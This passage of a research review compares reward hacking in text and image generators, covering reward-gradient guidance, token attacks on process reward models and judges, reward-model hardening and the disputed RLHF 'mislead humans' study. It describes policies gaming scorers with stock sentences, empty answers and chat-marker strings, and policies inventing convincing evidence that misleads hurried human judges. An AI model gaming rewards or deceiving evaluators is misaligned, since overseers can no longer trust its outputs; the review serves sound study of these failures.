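Here $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose "good" and "great" are equally likely and "great" receives 0.7 more noise. The weight of "great" is then 0.67 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.999 at $\tau = 0.1$, so at the lower temperature the blend is almost a real token. Ou, Pani and Li (2025) use this method in *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* to steer discrete diffusion models with reward gradients, and suggest a policy-gradient estimate for rewards that have no gradient.

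The straight-through estimator samples a real token with embedding $e_{\text{hard}}$ and feeds the reward model

$$e = e_{\text{soft}} + \text{sg}(e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}})$$

The operator sg treats the bracket as a constant during differentiation. The two copies of $e_{\text{soft}}$ cancel when the score is computed, so the reward model scores a real token, but the gradient still reaches the probabilities through the first $e_{\text{soft}}$. This gradient is inaccurate when the sampled token is far from the average.

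Tejaswi and colleagues propose EntRGi, which mixes the two inputs according to how uncertain the language model is:

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the token probabilities and $K$ is the vocabulary size. The weight $w$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. In the earlier three-word vocabulary, with "good" at (0, 0) and "great" at (3, 0), giving those two words a probability of 0.5 each makes $w = 0.69/1.10 = 0.63$. If the model then samples "great", the reward model receives (2.45, 0), which is 0.55 from "great". The average of the two words is 1.5 from either word.

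The protection is weaker with a real vocabulary, where $\log K$ is about 11. The same even choice between two words gives a weight of only 0.06, so the reward model receives something close to their average. EntRGi relies mostly on real tokens only where the language model is uncertain among a great many of them.

### Does the gradient lead text into exploits?

The researchers used these gradients to adjust the probabilities at each step before the language model selected a token. To detect exploitation, they scored the finished answers with LMUnit, a separate 72-billion-parameter judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. On prompts from RewardBench 2, choosing the best of four ordinary answers gave a training reward of 2.99 and an LMUnit score of 4.15. Choosing the best of four answers guided by EntRGi gave 3.91 and 4.25. The gradients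 raised the training reward without lowering the LMUnit score, but generating the answers took about twice as long.

Taking more gradient steps before each choice should reveal exploits. The table averages the published results across three reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each cell shows the best answer's training reward, then the LMUnit score.

| Gradient steps | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
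|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05, 4.28 | 4.31, 3.96 | 7.55, 4.08 |
| 3 | 6.52, 4.26 | 4.66, 4.02 | 7.89, 4.08 |
| 4 | 6.66, 4.30 | 4.82, 3.96 | 8.05, 4.12 |
| 5 | 6.79, 4.31 | 4.61, 3.96 | 7.94, 4.03 |

Tejaswi and colleagues write that LMUnit "collapses" beyond four steps and take this as a sign of overoptimization, but the drop is small. LMUnit fell by at most 0.09 points from four steps to five, and on RM-Bench the training reward fell too, so the optimizer was also failing to raise the reward it was optimizing. Exploitation would raise the reward while lowering the LMUnit score. The clearest example of this pattern is on JudgeBench, where LMUnit dropped by just 0.06 from three steps to four. On RewardBench 2, LMUnit dipped very slightly between one step and three while the reward rose, but both scores were highest at five steps.

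They also used the gradients for training, in a method called RGRL that generates answers with gradient guidance and then makes the language model more likely to write them. After the same number of steps, RGRL's reward was up to 70% (0.90 points) higher than that of diffu-GRPO, which learns from scores alone. The 70% figure comes from one language model on one set of prompts. Calculating gradients also takes time, and RGRL learned faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

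The 70% gain is weak evidence of better quality, because the researchers measured it with the same 0.6-billion-parameter reward model they trained against. They used LMUnit only for training-free guidance. A gain on the training reward alone could equally come from better answers or from exploitation. The runs were also short, with 500 steps, four prompts per step and 128-token answers.

Stronger evidence that reward gradients can exploit discrete sequences comes from biology. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara et al., 2025) introduced DRAKES, which sends reward gradients through a Gumbel-softmax approximation to train generators of DNA and protein sequences. Removing the KL penalty in the DNA experiment raised the sequences' predicted activity further but made them much less like natural sequences with high activity. The setting differs from text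 reward models because DNA has only four letters and the reward model predicted laboratory measurements, not human preferences. Still, discrete outputs did not stop the gradient from moving the generator away from realistic sequences.

For both text and images, policies trained only on reward scores, without reward gradients, exploit their rewards whether their outputs are discrete or continuous, so discrete outputs are not enough to prevent exploitation. Text with reward gradients is the least tested combination, because no experiment covered here trained a language model on reward gradients for long while tracking an independent measure of quality.

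| | Reward gradients | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous output** | Diffusion images: speckle, repeated styles and, in some runs, lower scores from other reward models | Diffusion images: fewer human votes for quality as the training score rises |
| **Discrete output** | Text: LMUnit falls by less than 0.1 points with up to five gradient steps. DNA: less natural sequences without a KL penalty | Token-based images: warped and merged objects. Text: padding, flattery and falling gold scores |

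## Are the flaws that token attacks find the same ones that trained models exploit?

Attacking a reward model takes far less compute than training a policy against it, so attacks would be a convenient safety test if they found the same flaws. The evidence suggests that they find only some of the flaws that trained policies exploit. A policy may not reach a weakness that an attack finds, and some scorers that withstood an attack still collapsed when policies were trained against them.

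### Three tests of process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* makes the most direct comparison. It covers Skywork-1.5B, Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B, three process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score. Qwen-7B is meant to locate the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

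The first tests applied simple edits to solutions and scored them with the two larger models. Rephrasing, padding, shortening or reordering a solution changed its average score by at most 0.04. Edits that broke the logic had larger but uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on Qwen-7B but by only 0.15 on Skywork-7B. Pairing a solution with the wrong question lowered it by 0.32 on Qwen-7B and 0.20 on Skywork-7B. The paper's text nevertheless describes Skywork-7B as better at catching mismatched questions, so that comparison is unreliable.

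The researchers next used a gradient attack, optimizing extra input to raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. On Skywork-1.5B, adding one continuous vector after each solution raised the score substantially. To find real tokens, they used the Gumbel-softmax method, which optimizes a blend of tokens at each position, and gradually increased a penalty on entropy until each blend was close to a single token. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

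| Model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 2025 problems, without and with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305, 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320, 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287, 0.245 |

On Skywork-1.5B, one token raised the score only a little, much less than one vector had, but 100 tokens brought it close to its maximum. The researchers did not try the continuous attack on the larger models, so we can't tell whether those models resisted the token attack because tokens are discrete or because the models have fewer weaknesses.

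Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the scores of a process reward model, either Skywork-1.5B or Qwen-7B. They did not do this with Skywork-7B. Against Skywork-1.5B, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. Against Qwen-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs. A policy this small would solve few of these problems anyway, so the low accuracy is less informative than what the policy wrote.

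Against Skywork-1.5B, it wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded versions scored 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

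of the gain. The rest survived rewording, but it is unlikely to reflect correct solutions, since the policy solved hardly any problems. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed their scores in the first test, though that test used the larger Skywork model. A reward model may thus ignore normal variation in style and still reward the extreme style that a policy develops.

Against Qwen-7B, the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, which announced that it would solve the problem step by step.

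### Did the attacks predict the training results?

The attack and the training run both succeeded on Skywork-1.5B and seem to have exploited related flaws. The optimized tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", and much of the policy's gain also came from style. The paper does not report whether the policy's solutions used the same words.

For Qwen-7B, the token attack failed but training succeeded within 100 steps. Resistance to token attacks may not predict resistance to training, because the attacker and the policy had different options. The attacker had to leave a flawed solution in place and could only insert tokens before it. A solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so if its steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it scores 0.1, and adding a perfect step does not help. The inserted tokens therefore had to change the score of the faulty step itself.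 The policy could leave that step out and write sentences with no mathematics, which contain no mathematical mistakes.

The attack may also have been too weak. The researchers ran 1,000 iterations on eight solutions with one random seed. Inserting a single token cut Qwen-7B's score from 0.658 to 0.355, so either every token lowers the score at that position or the search missed the ones that don't. Trying all of the roughly 150,000 tokens on all eight solutions would have shown which, and would have taken about 1.2 million evaluations.

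Testing with a small search budget can make a model look much more robust than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a retriever, a model that scores how well a passage fits a search query, to withstand simple edits. A search that kept 8 candidate texts for up to 128 rounds fooled it 9% of the time, while one that kept 16 for up to 512 rounds fooled it 78% of the time. The paper also found that larger models are not reliably safer, although *Reward Under Attack* had suggested size as the reason for Skywork-7B's resistance. In a different family of Skywork reward models, gradient-guided token swaps succeeded 86% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 68% with 3 billion and 88% with 8 billion.

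The policy found a text of about ten tokens that fools Qwen-7B. Zhao and colleagues had already published almost the same sentence in 2025, after one of their own policies collapsed into stock phrases. An attacker free to replace the whole solution could have tried that sentence first. Qwen-7B's apparent robustness therefore reflects where the attack searched more than how well discrete tokens protect a reward model.

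Li and colleagues provide three more cases, using judges that answer yes or no. The table lists them alongside the process reward models. For the judges, the attack column gives the share of MATH questions on which at least one string from a large collection passed as a correct answer.

| Scorer | Token attack | Training against the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Score rises from 0.24 to 0.95 | Score above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
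| Skywork-7B | Score rises from 0.29 to 0.35 | Not tested |
| Qwen-7B | Score falls from 0.66 to 0.44 | Score of 1.0, accuracy 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapse |
| Omni-Judge | 99% | No collapse |

General-Verifier failed in training because of a flaw that the strings did not test. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier often supplied an answer itself and then approved it. Its score of 0% also overstates its robustness, because Li and colleagues had found the strings by searching other models. Another type of string fooled it on 32% of MATH questions, and a blank space had also fooled it in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

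The result for Omni-Judge was the opposite. The strings that fooled it imitate the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat, and the small policy never found those strings.

### Hardening reward models against token swaps

Another way to test for overlap is to train a reward model to resist token swaps, then check whether it also becomes harder for a policy to exploit. If it does, token attacks and trained policies probably exploit some of the same flaws.

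Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models in several ways. They scrambled characters and words in the training answers, swapped tokens with the help of the gradient, or inserted unrelated sentences. In each case they added a penalty to the usual loss if the altered answer $\tilde y$ scored higher than the original $y$:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; R_\theta(x,\tilde y) - R_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $w$ sets the strength of the training. A swap that raises the score by 2 points adds a penalty of $4w$, while one that lowers it adds none. They also trained on token embeddings shifted a small distance in the direction that most increased the loss. Teaching the model to give paraphrases similar scores helped little, so they left this out of their combined method.

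They then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 100 prompts, editing each rejected answer for up to 512 rounds or until it outscored the preferred one. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The last column gives the average number of rounds that gradient-guided swaps needed, counting failures as 512.

| Hardened with | Scrambling | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Rounds for gradient-guided swaps |
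|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 94 |
| Scrambled text | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 176 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 258 |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 123 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 142 |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 272 |

Training on shifted embeddings gave little protection against token swaps, so fixing weaknesses in the embedding space leaves most of the weaknesses that token attacks can reach. No method gave much protection against swaps suggested by a language model, which produce text that is more readable than that of the other attacks and probably the closest to what a policy would write.

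The researchers next trained Llama policies against reward models with and without the combined hardening. Policies trained against the hardened models had a lower KL divergence per token. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, a language model judged answers to 1,774 prompts. Under the weaker of two KL penalties, it preferred the policy trained with hardening in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 42.6%. Under the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are statistically significant but small. The policy trained without hardening also beat the original Llama model, so hardening had little outright damage to prevent.

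This experiment can't isolate the effect of token swaps, because every hardened reward model used in policy training received the combined treatment. Hardening at medium strength also raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 66.9% to 67.8%, which might explain the better policy. But at high strength, accuracy was 67.1%, nearly the same as without hardening, and the judge still preferred the resulting policy, which suggests that robustness helped.

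### Using a policy to find the flaws

Bukharin and colleagues look for flaws by training an adversarial policy. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: the target, with score $R_1$, and a second model, with score $R_2$. The adversarial policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

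where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes failing to beat this average worse than any success. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while one that scores 2 on both earns −18. This steers the policy toward answers that only the target overrates.

Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100% of cases on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, and in 83% and 79% on two NVIDIA models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time. The models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model overrated text without punctuation.

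Ordinary training seldom produces such answers. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a normal policy for three times as long as was best for quality. In a simulation with a known gold measure, only 1.3% of its answers met their strict test for an exploit, compared with 100% for the adversarial policy. Many of its answers were good but had quirks such as too much formatting.

Repairing the flaws still made later training safer. In each of two rounds, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary answer preferred to an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After the second round, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the simulation, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that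 quality held up for longer. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took about three times as much compute as standard training. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too alike.

Part of Adv-RM's benefit may come from training the reward model on unusual bad answers of any kind. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with answers written for other prompts, also did well, although training was less stable than with Adv-RM. Adv-RM's attacker is a language model that starts from ordinary text, so it finds flaws that a policy can reach. Its results therefore don't show that token-swap attacks find the flaws that trained models exploit.

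Flaws found in this way may carry over to other tasks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a policy trained to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic, without being rewarded for it. A detector that used the reward model's internal activity to learn to recognize exploits in one domain also helped suppress them in others.

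In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to write wrong but plausible steps while a process reward model learned to catch them. They report that solvers guided by this reward model averaged 3.4 points higher accuracy than those guided by the strongest comparable one. The reward model was used to choose among sampled steps, not to train a policy. It is also unclear whether this training would have protected Qwen-7B, since the sentence that fooled it contains no wrong step.

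### Hardening a judge against strings

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of whether token attacks and training find the same flaws. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on strings from their search, then trained policies against it. On MATH, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42 per run of 8,000 outputs. On grade-school arithmetic, 3 of 10 runs collapsed before the fine-tuning and none did afterwards.

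Across both datasets, 88% of the answers that the original judge wrongly accepted were empty. Li and colleagues say the policies found the empty answer independently, outside the range of the attack strings. The policies also produced some text resembling the chat markers that the search had found. The hardened judge nearly eliminated both exploits, and accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74. Token attacks and training therefore found some of the same flaws in this judge, and hardening it also largely fixed one that only training had found. But the fine-tuning data included ordinary wrong solutions as well as the strings. Fine-tuning a judge on the wrong solutions alone would show how much of the improvement came from the strings.

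## How much of the gap between text and images comes from how exploitation is measured?

Even when reward models are equally flawed, exploitation can look more common in images than in text if researchers train image generators for longer, use smaller reward models for images, or notice flaws more easily in images. There is some evidence for each of these explanations, but no experiment has measured how much of the gap they account for.

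### Image runs often go on for longer

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, but the researchers used rewards from preference models only in the final 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward model's score rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, and the researchers trained it on 66,000 pairs, chosen so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The KL penalty constrained the policy only weakly. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the first stage, whose settings the last stage mostly kept, replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

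Other text recipes also include safeguards. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and at most one pass through the prompts, and saved the policy every five steps. *RLBFF* (2025) allowed three passes and saved every ten steps. Frequent saving lets developers pick a version from before quality declined. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a reward model with 235 billion parameters that compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and adjusted the rewards for length, which counters the best-known text exploit, making answers longer, before anyone measures it.

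The table adds an academic text recipe from *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) and two image recipes, from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) and *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026).

| Recipe | Medium | Reward model | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Text | Same architecture as the policy | 400 |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | Text | 8 billion parameters | About 420 |
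| *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* | Images | Built on a diffusion model | 780 |
| *Flow-Map GRPO* | Images | PickScore, about 1 billion parameters | 1,500 |
| *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* | Images | HPS, about 1 billion parameters, and others | About 3,000 |

The image runs were longer, and PickScore and HPS are small compared with text reward models. Both differences should make exploitation more visible in images, since Gao and colleagues found that quality peaks later with larger reward models. But update counts are only a rough guide to training length, because batch sizes differ. The studies' aims also differed, since DeepSeek wanted a good product and stopped early, while Hong and colleagues wanted to observe exploitation and kept going. Longer training can't explain every case either, because *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*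 reports that image generators can begin to exploit automatic checks very early.

Image researchers also count more kinds of damage as exploitation than text researchers do. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) checks its generators with automatic scorers for aesthetics, image quality and human preference. Training on PickScore without a KL penalty raised all of these scores, but the generator then produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise, which the paper counts as reward hacking. The gold model of Gao and colleagues scored one answer at a time, so it could not have detected whether a language model had started giving everyone much the same answer.

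### Text errors that people miss

Readers spot gibberish immediately, but a wrong argument or a faulty program can take a long time to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether training on human feedback makes such errors harder to find.

The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another on general chatbot preference data. The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The policy, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied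 on a few simple tests.

They then sampled 250 questions for each task and recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had 3 minutes per answer, with the passage available, or 10 minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often their verdicts were wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong output on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

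| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the policies' outputs after training, although the policies were hardly more often correct. The judges made no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs when these came from the trained policy. The trained policy argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test a judge wrote.

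The question-answering judges had a nearly impossible task even before training, because reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes requires about five times a normal reading speed. Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, and with the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than that after training. The result therefore applies to hurried checking, not to text in general.

### A disputed result

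Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the policy received only the beginning of each passage. According to GPT-4o, that was too little to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

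Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the general reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. The score and accuracy rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. Next, they kept the other two changes but again cut the policy's passages short and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain the original pattern.

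The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not use human judges, so they neither replicated nor refuted the finding that people make more errors. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the critique. They argue that many companies shorten inputs to save computation, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it.

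*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is related but not a replication. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, but it also used more misleading language, including vague qualifiers and claims without evidence. High ratings can therefore hide this kind of exploit. The experiment did not measure how often people with limited time accept wrong answers.

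### Image exploits are not always obvious

Some image exploits are easy to see, such as a map that has become a giant banner. Others can be seen only by comparing the picture with its caption. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* shows late-stage pictures that contain people the caption didn't call for, or that have drifted toward animation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a trained generator beat its base model 64% of the time according to one preference model and 58% according to PickScore. But the researchers examined 205 failures and found garbled lettering, as well as pictures that looked like film stills when the caption specified another style. A viewer would have to read the caption to know that the film stills were wrong.

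Automatic judges also miss image flaws. In Hong and colleagues' test, HPS failed to distinguish clean pictures from visibly flawed ones. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. For each of 398 captions, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Bhatnagar compared this picture with a single one from a version of the generator trained with Flow-GRPO. The table shows how often people, an object detector similar to the training reward, and a second vision-language model judged each method's picture correct.

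| Judge | Best of 16 | Trained generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

The detector recognized 90% of the trained generator's correct pictures but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 pictures. The vision-language model accepted 35% of the wrong best-of-16 pictures, compared with 19% of the trained generator's wrong ones. A similar model had already picked each best-of-16 picture over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have mistakes that such models miss. Optimization had the same effect in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where people found the remaining wrong outputs harder to reject.

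Two labelers gave the same verdict on 98 of 100 pictures, and another pair agreed on 93 of 100. But no published study appears to have given people a few seconds per picture and measured how many exploits they missed. The belief that image exploits are obvious rests largely on published examples, which researchers choose because the flaws are clear.

### How missed flaws can create a gap

Let $e$ be the true share of flawed outputs, $s$ the share of these that a judge rejects, and $f$ the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly rejects. The share of outputs that appear flawed is

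$$e_{\text{observed}} = s\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose that 40% of images and 40% of texts are flawed, and that judges wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. If judges catch 90% of the flawed images, they would reject 42% of all images. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges caught only 35% of wrong answers after training with the task-specific reward model. If judges caught flawed texts at that rate, they would reject 20% of all texts. Images would then appear flawed about twice as often as texts, even though the true rates are the same.

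If researchers know $s$ and $f$, they can solve the formula for $e$, but they have to measure both again after training. The same judges had caught 59% of wrong answers before training, so 30% of texts would have appeared flawed then. Text quality would therefore seem to improve by ten points during training even if it did not change.

### Why raw scores cannot be compared

A 2-point increase on one reward model may be larger or smaller than a 20-point increase on another. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, and training choices affect how far apart the scores are. In Flow-GRPO's experiments, PickScore rose from 21.7 to 23.4. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selecting pictures with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 0.33 to 1.22, but we can't tell from these two gains which method optimized more strongly.

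Tamber and colleagues made their text reward models comparable by subtracting the initial policy's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. The result depends on which outputs are used to calculate the standard deviation. Suppose average scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, while scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. A gain of 2 points is then 2 standard deviations within a prompt but only 0.63 across all answers. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) adds that the highest reward a generator can reach differs between captions, so even a single reward model's scores aren't directly comparable across captions.

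Percentiles avoid the problem of scale. If a trained policy's output scores higher than 94% of the base model's outputs for the same prompt, that result means the same thing on any reward model. But percentiles are of little use for extreme outputs, because every output that scores above the best base sample gets the same percentile.

### Which units could serve both media?

Researchers can measure KL divergence for any generator, but they do it differently for text and images. A text policy's token choices make up the answer, so adding up the divergence over tokens gives the divergence between finished answers. Flow-GRPO adds it up over denoising steps, and because two generators can reach the same picture by different routes, the sum can exceed the divergence between finished pictures. The sum also depends on how much noise researchers add during denoising. Under Flow-GRPO's formula, the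 same change to the generator halfway through denoising counts as about 32 times as many nats at a noise level of 0.1 as at the usual 0.7. A KL coefficient of 0.01 therefore doesn't penalize the same amount of change in text and images.

Counting reward queries is simpler. The academic text recipe scored 256 answers in each of about 420 updates, or roughly 107,000 in total, and an image run could have the same budget. But a query that returns a gradient gives an optimizer far more information than one that returns only a score, so query counts are suitable only for comparing methods that receive scores alone. More queries also don't always mean more optimization. In *Flash-BoN*, the ImageReward score reached 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and hardly changed for the rest of the five-minute search.

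Compute reflects how much work an attack takes, but also the size of the generator. One image run in *Flow-OPD* (2026) took about 1,600 GPU-hours, while R1 took about 41,000. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) points out that image studies often count the generator's computation but not the scoring model's. Leaving it out would hardly matter in Bhatnagar's experiment, where an image took 1.75 seconds to generate and 0.04 seconds to score.

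The most direct way to measure exploitation is to compare the loss on the gold measure at an equal gain in the training reward. *Explore or Converge?* does a version of this for images by training every method until its aesthetic score is close to 6.0 and then comparing the other metrics. The results of such comparisons can still differ between experiments. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that runs with and without a KL penalty show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards, so the penalty mainly slows hacking down. In Flow-GRPO, however, both kinds of run reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but a measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it.

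### The same n in both media

Best-of-16 uses the same number of queries for text and images and, when outputs rarely repeat, gives the same KL divergence of $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$ nats. In Bhatnagar's experiment, a single base picture passed both automatic judges for 41.2% of captions. Choosing the best of 16 with PickScore raised this to 46.5%, and choosing with the vision-language model raised it to 58.8%. Always choosing a correct picture when there was one would have raised it to 75.6%. PickScore achieved 15% of the possible gain, and the vision-language model 51%.

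For text, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with the earlier example values, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, gives a gold score gain of 0.63 standard deviations at 1.84 nats. If gold scores are normally distributed, a perfect picker would gain 1.77, so this reward model achieves 36% of the possible gain. That is between the two image results, and the choice of picker matters more than the medium. The comparison is only illustrative, because the text values are hypothetical and PickScore was trained on general preferences, not on counting objects.

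Results also vary within text. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that accuracy on grade-school mathematics rises and then falls as $n$ grows, while *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds reward hacking on some datasets but not others. Comparing one text dataset with one image dataset could therefore make either medium look easier to exploit.

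Even comparing text and images at equal KL may be unfair, because the optimizer can select for flaws the base model already produces. Suppose that 5% of an image generator's pictures have warped hands, 0.1% of a language model's answers have an equally serious flaw, and both reward models rank the flawed outputs highest. Best-of-16 then returns a flawed picture 56% of the time and a flawed answer 1.6% of the time, a gap that comes entirely from the base models. KL also doesn't measure how noticeable a change is. A faint pattern that the base model never draws could add hundreds of nats without anyone seeing it, while giving every picture a style that one in ten already has adds only 2.3 nats.

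### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have optimized text and images under one protocol. Part of the comparison would not even require training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the ideal policy under a KL penalty changes the gold score $r^*$ by

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{\tilde r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\tilde r/\beta}\big]}\right)$$

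where $\tilde r$ is the reward model's score. The result does not depend on the outputs being text. Researchers could draw 1,000 base outputs per prompt in each medium, obtain both scores for each, and calculate how the gold score would change as the penalty weakens. This would miss exploits too rare to appear among the samples, so training would still be necessary.

A full experiment could proceed as follows:

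1. Use one multimodal model to generate both text and image tokens, and add a diffusion model to test continuous outputs.
2. Train the text and image reward models from the same starting network, with the same annotators, until they predict new preferences equally well.
3. Optimize against both with best-of-n and with the same policy-gradient method, and save outputs at equal percentile gains in reward.
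4. Have people compare these outputs with the base model's, without knowing which is which. Plant known flaws to measure how many they catch, and give them enough time to catch the same share in both media.
5. Repeat the comparison with a short time limit, and measure variety in both media.

Comparing the patient judges with the hurried ones would show how much of the gap comes from flaws that people miss. If people preferred the optimized outputs about half the time, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between text and images would take about 1,600 comparisons in each medium. That is several times as many as Wen and colleagues or Bhatnagar used for a single condition.
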